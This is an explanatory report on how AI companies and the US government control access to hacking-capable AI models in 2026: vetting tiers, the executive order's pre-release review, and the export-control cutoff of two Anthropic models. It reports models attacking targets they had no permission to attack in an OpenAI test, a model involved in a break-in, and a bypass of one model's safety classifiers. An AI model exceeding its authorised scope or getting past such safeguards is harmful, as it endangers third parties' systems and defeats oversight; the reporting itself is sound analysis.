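OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026, a week after Glasswing, and let vetted security professionals apply to use it from the start. That month it also published a cyber-security action plan, with "Democratizing cyber defense" as the first of five pillars. It then released GPT-5.5-Cyber in the spring, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The access scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has been part of a wider initiative named Daybreak since May, according to The Hacker News (2026).

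Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes complaints from many defenders that frontier models refused legitimate requests. With OpenAI's public models, filters outside the model block some requests before the user gets an answer, and the model itself is also trained to refuse certain requests. In August OpenAI created a tier called Daybreak Blue, which removed the outside filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading general model. Another tier, Daybreak Red, added specialist models trained to refuse less.

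The second level of access makes far more difference to offensive work than the first. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. With its filters on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and Daybreak Blue raised this only to 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. A team that needs to prove a flaw is exploitable therefore needs Red, though Blue may still help a great deal with malware analysis or checking a patch, which this test did not cover.

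Blue has also fallen behind on newer models. By late November, OpenAI had eased refusals for Blue members on older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. On the two Astra models, vetted Blue defenders face the same safeguards as any other customer. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue.

Individuals can join Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Red is for organisations, with a few exceptions. Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and by default its API accepts requests only from networks OpenAI has approved. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen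 security more broadly, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI charges $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written for GPT-6 Cyber, slightly less than Anthropic charges for Mythos Preview. OpenAI says the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even where Astra doesn't refuse. But according to Riley, Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, approved customers are paying mostly for fewer refusals and better behaviour.

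After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives the model a hard assignment and surrounds it with easy targets it has no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those targets in 0.07% of runs, down from 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Vetting users does not prevent this kind of failure, so a programme that admits thousands of organisations depends heavily on the model attacking only what it has permission to attack.

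OpenAI also watches its users more closely than before. Its new measures include more frequent checks with the company when somebody asks for high-risk work, and extra monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share it. This angered security researchers, who feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Defenders have to place a lot of trust in their supplier, because a session may contain unpublished flaws and the methods a researcher earns a living from.

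### Money for defenders without a budget

Infrastructure operators have long lacked the budget, staff and time for cyber defence (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, 2026). A programme based on inviting large software companies reaches these low-maturity critical actors only through their suppliers. On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion to reach the operators directly.

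OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. It offers them subsidised access, training and technical help. One pilot works through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies, including hospitals and schools, with security. OpenAI had earlier offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and help after attacks on US water systems.

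OpenAI's $1 billion is ten times Anthropic's original pledge, but it comes as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants users to spend within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The credit presumably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion, and the scheme will also bring it customers. A utility can find a lot of flaws in the six months from September 2026 to March 2027, but the credit would not pay to replace a pump controller that is too old to patch.

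When OpenAI made the commitment, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. The organisations included defence and law-enforcement bodies, which Anthropic treats with more caution.

### Google and Microsoft

Google began later and with a smaller model. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it offered only to governments and trusted partners and presented as a cheaper alternative to large security models. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither a price nor its selection criteria.

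The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) says that Google gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, infrastructure operators, and technology platforms that many others rely on. Members use the model inside CodeMender, a Google tool that finds flaws, writes patches and checks them, so a hospital that joins doesn't have to build its own software around the model. Google's charity has separately put $36 million into 35 clinics that give free, hands-on security help to American hospitals, schools and utilities. This help may be more useful than a better model to an organisation with no security staff.

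Google also used Fairwind to give defenders its full-sized frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, before other customers. The defenders' version came without the cyber guardrails, according to Zorz (2026) in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*.

Organisations apply to Google DeepMind's programme through their Google Cloud account team. *Fairwind Program* says that the company checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Only staff in security, incident-response or testing teams may use the cyber model. Their employer must track their use and may not share or resell access.

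Microsoft takes part as a user and a distributor. It was a launch partner in Glasswing, and Anthropic's customers can use all three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program through Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models. Microsoft is also speeding up work on its own frontier models, according to CX Today, after an agreement in April made its licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive.

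### The terms side by side

| | Glasswing (Anthropic, April–October 2026) | Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, now) | Daybreak (OpenAI) | Fairwind (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Selected makers and operators of critical software, about 200 by June | Individuals in the lowest tier, organisations in all three | Individuals in Blue, organisations in Blue and Red | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms and security partners |
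| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic, jointly with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | Google |
| Vetting and security | Anthropic's security requirements | Identity or business check; proof of skill and staff background checks in the upper tiers | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; stronger checks for Red; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Background check on the organisation; sign-in that resists phishing |
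| What use is monitored | Not set out at launch | Anthropic keeps session records and reviews flagged cases | OpenAI monitors for misuse and for rule-breaking by the model | Members must track their employees' use |
| What members report back | Lessons, where they are able to share them | No duty to report flaws in the public guide | No duty to report flaws in the public guide | No duty to report flaws in the launch announcement |
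| Who sees the findings | The partner and anyone it tells | The member; Anthropic's reviewers in flagged cases | The member; OpenAI may use session data for safety | The member; Google promises to protect customer data |
| Who pays | Anthropic up to $100 million, then the partner | The member, with credits for some open-source developers | The member, with $1 billion in subsidies for essential services | Google had published no price at the July pilot |

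All three companies monitor for misuse or require members to do so, but they ask for little information about repairs. A member that finds a serious flaw in its own product can fix it or leave it unfixed without telling the AI company or any government. The maintainer of an open-source project still hears about a flaw if the finder follows the usual disclosure rules. Limited reporting protects trade secrets and makes organisations more willing to join, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what early access has achieved.

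### A few defenders or many?

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI took different views of how many defenders to admit. The case for a small group is that one company's repairs can protect many people. When Apple repairs a flaw in the iPhone's software, everyone with a supported phone can install the repair without having access to the model. A few dozen such companies cover a large share of the world's shared code. The next thousand members would each add much less protection, while bringing more accounts to steal and more employees who might misuse them. Anthropic also had no safeguards in April that it trusted to stop misuse, so its main protection was choosing its users carefully.

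Restricting a model to a small group may not keep others from getting access. According to *Openai daybreak security ai*, a web page that appears to be an unofficial copy of an article in The Verge, at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos while it was restricted to Glasswing. The evidence is thin, but the claim is plausible because some of the partners employ tens of thousands of people.

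Critics also object that narrow access is unfair. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive compliance, while the open-source projects they depend on cannot. Other people then use automated tools to hunt for bugs in independent maintainers' code. He is right about the top tiers, since neither Anthropic's Red Team Access nor OpenAI's Red accepts applications from individuals. His point is weaker for the lower tiers, because a maintainer can join them with a paid plan and proof of identity, and both companies offer credits to open-source developers.

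Early access also gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco all sell security products, and they had Mythos Preview when most of their rivals did not. OpenAI's ordinary members may not use Daybreak to serve customers, but since June members of its partner programme have been able to put GPT-5.5 with reduced restrictions into the products they sell, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for customer products in October, but by early December it was accepting them for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. A reasonable argument for favouring such firms is that a small hospital will probably never run a frontier model itself and may well buy protection from a company that does. The argument would be stronger if the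 AI companies published how they pick their partners, so that competitors could see why they were not chosen.

OpenAI argues for wide access because a great many organisations have systems that only they can fix. Apple, for example, can't repair a payment system that a bank wrote for itself, or a city's badly configured firewall. OpenAI also wants access to be granted quickly, because each month an organisation waits for approval is a month lost from defenders' head start, which its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the "defender's window". Anthropic's own estimate that hundreds of thousands will need access supports OpenAI's argument for making it widely available.

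The main objection is that vetting confirms users' identities but can't establish their intentions. A passport check won't reveal that a tester also sells flaws, or stop a criminal from hijacking an honest user's session. With thousands of users, some such misuse is close to certain, and a developer has to rely on monitoring to catch it. Thorough vetting would reduce the risk, but it is slow, as Anthropic's backlog of Red Team applications shows, and developers opened access for the sake of speed.

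By the autumn the two companies had largely converged on "manage access", with lower tiers open to many users and a top tier open to few. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first restricted GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, for fear that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. Anthropic now accepts individuals. It has also become more open than OpenAI in one respect, because it eases the safeguards on its best models even for the lowest tier, which OpenAI does not yet do.

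Starting with a few members and then widening access quickly seems the most defensible course, because the largest gains come from the first few dozen members and the danger is greatest before a developer has working safeguards. But access widened slowly. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program did not include Mythos models until 6 October, six months after Glasswing began. In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found to be about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. An independent researcher who got Mythos through Anthropic's programme therefore had a head start of four to eight weeks over anyone with the hardware to run Moonshot's model.

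## What does the US government ask for before a model is released?

The AI companies chose most members of these programmes themselves. Under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the US government asks the companies for access to their most capable models before any other outsider gets it, and for a say in who gets access next. A developer may refuse both requests.

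### What section 3 says

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is an executive order, which directs federal agencies, so its duties fall on officials rather than companies. It gave three departments 60 days to produce a secret test and a voluntary framework for using it. The departments were the Treasury, Homeland Security (acting through CISA) and the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department (acting through the NSA).

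The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The departments must consult NIST, CAISI's parent body, when they design the scheme, but the NSA director need not consult NIST on the decision. That is a little odd, since CAISI already tests unreleased models under its own agreements with five developers.

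The order is ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. It assigns "such a determination" to the director, but the sentence before it is about where to set the threshold, so the phrase could mean only that decision. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, takes it to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

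The framework has to let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners are meant to use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

A developer that opens an unreleased model to officials risks its most valuable property. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cyber-security, intellectual property, use, nondisclosure and insider risk (the danger that somebody with legitimate access leaks or steals the model). It doesn't spell out these rules or specify whether the government gets a copy of the parameters or only a connection to the developer's servers, which would be much safer for the developer. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised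 developers to examine the terms carefully before opting in.

The end of Section 3 states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer applies only to Section 3. As another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, points out, it does not mention export controls, and a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them. The US government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models ten days after the signing.

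### Thirty days before what?

The 30 days in the order end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw the government as a trusted partner too. The government gets the model first, the partners second and the public last, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *What the new AI executive order means for businesses that use AI*. Some accounts get the 30 days wrong, including *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026), which says that companies would submit models 30 days before "a full public release".

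A developer that gives the government the full 30 days, and then gives its partners another 30, must have the model ready two months before its public release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release timetables, and partner access would add to that. Thirty days is a maximum, so offering two days would also be consistent with the order's text.

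The time the government takes before a release shortens the defenders' head start. If rivals keep working in the meantime, a 30-day wait uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models that AISI estimated in July. The loss is smaller if officials use the month to find flaws in important software and report them to the maintainers, but section 3 does not require this.

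An earlier draft of the order could have used up far more of defenders' lead time. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in early May the White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The draft order that followed reportedly required a 90-day review, most of a four-month lead. This detail comes from Tech Jack Solutions, a website that summarised news reports the White House had not confirmed. The website also said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted 14 days, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks lobbied Trump directly before he called off the signing. The order he signed some weeks later made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days, much closer to what the companies had reportedly wanted.

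### An imagined model, week by week

Suppose an American developer finishes a closed model that is better at hacking than anything on sale. In week 1, the developer asks the government whether the order covers the model. The order leaves it to the developer to ask and specifies who will answer, but sets no deadline. The developer may be unable to predict the answer, because the threshold is classified and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order also provides no appeal if the developer thinks the test was faulty.

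If the NSA director decides at the end of week 2 that the model is covered, and the developer offers the full 30 days, early access would run into week 7. The text sets the upper limit and names the kinds of protection the developer should get, but it doesn't specify which officials may use the model, what they test, or whether they may use it for anything else. The last gap is somewhat concerning because the NSA gathers foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting flaws in other countries' systems, and for a month it would have a tool for finding flaws that no outside defender had. The rules on "use" may forbid using the model this way, but the public can't check.

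During the same weeks, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners. The order states the purpose of choosing them and says that the two sides collaborate, but it sets no criteria, no maximum number of partners and no way to settle a disagreement. If the developer wants to include a French bank and the government objects, section 3 does not specify who decides. An organisation left off the list also has no remedy under the order, because section 5 states that the order creates no right enforceable in court.

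The partners get the model in week 7. Even if officials have concluded by then that it is too dangerous, section 3 gives them no power to stop the release or require better safeguards. The order limits how long the government can have the model first, but it sets no minimum period for the partners, so the developer decides when to launch to the public. If it launched in week 8, a hospital on the list would have had the model for about a week before everybody else.

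### A framework that only participants can read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the finished version with staff from AI companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the White House did not intend to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia as attending, and Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds Microsoft. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

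The executive order makes the benchmarking process classified, but it does not require the secrecy around the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Outsiders therefore know about the framework only from leaks. Sources told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. A mixed group of officials carries out the review. The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If she is right, the framework is more demanding of companies than the order suggests, because developers use their unreleased models internally.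 One such model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. This makes technical sense because testing an early version can understate the finished model's capabilities, as happened with Mythos Preview. But a developer that learns of a serious problem a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it.

Open-weight models are exempt, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' sources added that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. The exemption changes little for Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which was unlikely to send its models to the NSA anyway. It matters more for American developers. Unlike a closed model, an open model can't be withdrawn once people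 have downloaded its parameters, so a government warning could make a difference only before release. The exemption spares American open-weight developers some trouble, but Nolan reports that some of them fear it will push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved".

On 27 August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. A week later, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations...* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework from the campaign group Protect Democracy. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions...*), and there was no sign of a release by early December.

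The administration has since made progress on a separate, nonbinding agreement with SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and accepted deadlines for setting up internal controls on model safety, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors may make the companies' promises easier to check, but hiring them does not clarify how a utility can become a trusted partner.

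### Is the secrecy justified?

The NSA has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it published the test, the test could end up in models' training data, as OpenAI feared ExploitBench had. Foreign intelligence services would also learn which kinds of attack the NSA can test for. And a developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

These reasons hardly apply to the framework, which, judging by the leaks, seems to consist mostly of procedures. Officials could black out anything that would help a thief, such as how they store the models. A column in Semafor argues instead that the government has no real method to hide yet, and compares AI testing to aviation in the 1920s. It concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by secret methods. The column may well be right that there is no real method yet, but if the framework contains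 so little, publishing it would do little harm.

Voluntary cooperation is easier to defend. Officials set this scheme up in 60 days, far faster than Congress usually passes a law, and companies will probably show more to officials who can't punish them for what they find. The Biden White House had already obtained voluntary promises of safety testing from leading developers in 2023. Even a critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction". But voluntary schemes tend to become less voluntary over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out to face informal pressure once their competitors have joined, and some critics already call the arrangement a licence in practice.

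The Cato analyst, Juan Londoño, was more worried about discretion. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, he warned that vague criteria and a government role in choosing partners could let an administration use the scheme against companies. A security company that gets a model a month before its rivals can build products on it first, and a bank with early access can repair its systems while other banks wait. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be one of the most sought-after things in corporate America and described widespread confusion about it. There is no public evidence that the administration has favoured its friends, but without published criteria, favouritism would be very hard to detect.

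Critics also object to the NSA both writing the standard and applying it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this arrangement leaves no qualified outsider able to catch the agency's mistakes. The NSA could set the threshold too high and let a dangerous model through without review, or set it too low and hold up useful models for a month. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, argued, as Nolan reports, that the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA knows how the most capable states break into computers, and a civilian agency would struggle to match that knowledge. But the NSA could share it with the testers without also making the final decision. Foreign developers may be reluctant to take part in either case, since few governments would want a national AI company to hand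 its best model to American intelligence.

Secrecy favours the large companies, because they have read the rules. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right made this complaint in a letter to the White House in September, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the campaign with the Center for Democracy and Technology, had already written in August, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Most small developers lose little, since they have no model near the frontier to submit. But the secrecy does hurt a company that is catching up fast, which can't tell whether its next model will have to spend a month with the government, and a small security firm that would like to be a trusted partner and doesn't know how to apply.

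### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes on 9 October. The first would bring in independent assessors from federally funded research and development centres, research organisations that work mainly for the government. The Federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the example of FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor examines them.

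Under the second, simpler change, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, based on the function an organisation performs. A regional power company could then check whether it qualified, and a company that was passed over could at least point to the criterion it thought it met.

The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. These resources would do less to prevent delays than to meet the need for facilities. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made three launches in less than two weeks. If an assessor had needed two weeks with each new model before the government's 30 days began, defenders would have waited about six weeks for every model. If the assessor had worked within the 30 days, it would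 have had to handle several models at once. Secure buildings wouldn't help much with that workload, because the centres would need people who can test a model's hacking ability safely, which AISI's July incident showed is hard even for a specialist institute.

The centres are also less independent than the proposal implies. They have no financial stake in the developers' success, but they work under contract to the Department of War, which includes the NSA. They may hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark is poor.

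With less work, the centres could audit the benchmark a few times a year instead of checking every model. They could look for tests that have become too easy, as ExploitBench did within months, and check whether the threshold still separates dangerous models from ordinary ones. The audits would not delay any release, and they would address most of the federation's worry about unchecked errors. They would not catch a wrong decision about a particular model, so a developer that disputed its result should be able to ask for a second opinion.

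Publishing the criteria for partners need not delay anything and requires no new laboratory. It might save time, because organisations that plainly don't qualify would not apply. It is the easiest of the critics' requests to grant, and it would do the most for the hospitals, banks and utilities whose protection is a stated aim of the order.

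## What happened when Washington cut off two models in June 2026?

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The company said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

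Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which included a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Officials had not finished designing that scheme, and Commerce instead used export-control law, which normally keeps sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals.

### A licence requirement in a private letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that certain transactions now need an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department fairly often sends such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

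Lutnick's letter was far broader. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times (2026), it required a licence for any export of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or any foreign person. It also covered "deemed exports". US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the licence requirement also applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) adds that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

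The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

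Both are an awkward fit for an AI model that people use over the internet. A Fable customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, and the model's parameters never leave the company's control. Commerce had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The military-intelligence rule is also tied to particular countries, whereas this order applied worldwide. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the counterargument that access to a capability may matter as much strategically as possession of the technology. That is a good reason to write a new rule, but it doesn't show that the existing rules applied.

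No court has decided the point. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The company dropped the case once the models came back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

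Lutnick said he feared that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models for its cloud customers, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. The administration says Anthropic then failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release.

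Anthropic replied the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that applying a similar standard to everyone would halt all new frontier models. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), disclosed that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

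Anthropic says it sets the classifiers that screen requests to Fable to refuse many that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, the bypass found by Amazon's researchers got requests within this margin past the classifiers, but not the dangerous ones. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. But if its tests are right, a Chinese intelligence service had little to gain from the bypass, since it could do the same work with a Chinese model.

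The government could reasonably have worried that a bypass found within three days would lead to worse ones. AISI had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic had spent two months publicly stressing how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

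A bypass of Fable's safeguards doesn't explain the ban on Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Concern about China may explain it better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says that officials thought some partners were too closely linked to the country, and that they reportedly had a South Korean telecoms company in mind.

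Others suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists the bypass, the South Korean company and this feud as rival explanations, and doubts that anyone will ever know which was decisive. The feud may have made officials quicker to act, but it can't fully explain the cutoff, since they also held back a model from OpenAI two weeks later.

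### Who lost access

Fable's users lost the most capable model available to the public, and a small number of Project Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5. Anthropic's other public models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so most customers could return to the models they had used the week before.

Some Glasswing members also kept Mythos Preview, the model from April. Cisco and Dragos, a security firm that specialises in operational technology, confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Outlook Business reports that ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, had been invited to join Glasswing and learned on the day of the order that it would not get in, but heise online reports that ENISA lost access it already had. Anthropic did not explain who kept the older model and why. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US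 order* attributes the uneven access to the export rule. That would fit the letter, which referred to "Mythos" without a version number, although Anthropic described the order as covering only the two new models.

Defenders mainly lost time. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test new ways of working, and that the halt would cut this short. She also warned that a ban by nationality would "fracture teams", because security companies employ many foreigners. Fable was unavailable for almost three weeks, roughly a tenth of the lead over open-weight models that AISI estimated in July. Defenders who could keep using Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost less.

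The damage was limited partly by luck. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, pointed out in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) that nobody had had time to build important systems around Fable. He expected serious failures at companies around the world if the government had pulled Opus 4.8 instead, because few had tested a replacement.

### The Stamos letter

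On Sunday 14 June, Stamos published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the restrictions. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by that Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Nusca's *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (2026) names the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the NSA, among the signatories. Staff from Google, Nvidia and Adobe also signed.

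The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They wrote that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do, and that Chinese developers were only months behind. They also mocked the idea that Fable's safeguards were lax, since security professionals had joked on launch day about how much it refused.

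The letter is in some tension with itself, because if Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at hacking, as the signatories claimed, defenders can't have lost much when Washington cut off two of them. Stamos took a more careful position when he told Hendrix that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and especially strong at writing exploits, but that models had overtaken human bug-hunters the year before. On that view, the order did modest harm to defenders and even less to attackers, who could go on using whatever they had.

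Stamos's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. When American regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, he said, Boeing knows why and what it has to fix. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. The letter asked for rules based on scientific evaluation and made through a public process, with time for companies to fix problems before the government acts. Stamos would have applied the rules to a model's ability to build complete, working exploits, because finding bugs already cost little. He works for Corridor, an AI security start-up, so he has a commercial interest in access to good models, but many of his co-signatories have spent their careers criticising technology companies.

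### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor put the list at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time".

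Fable 5 stayed off, so for four days approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public could not use the safer one. The government had imposed differential access, which until then had been a policy that AI companies chose for themselves.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, which hinders the defenders the safeguards are meant to help. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applied to the old safeguards, the case for an emergency ban looks weaker.

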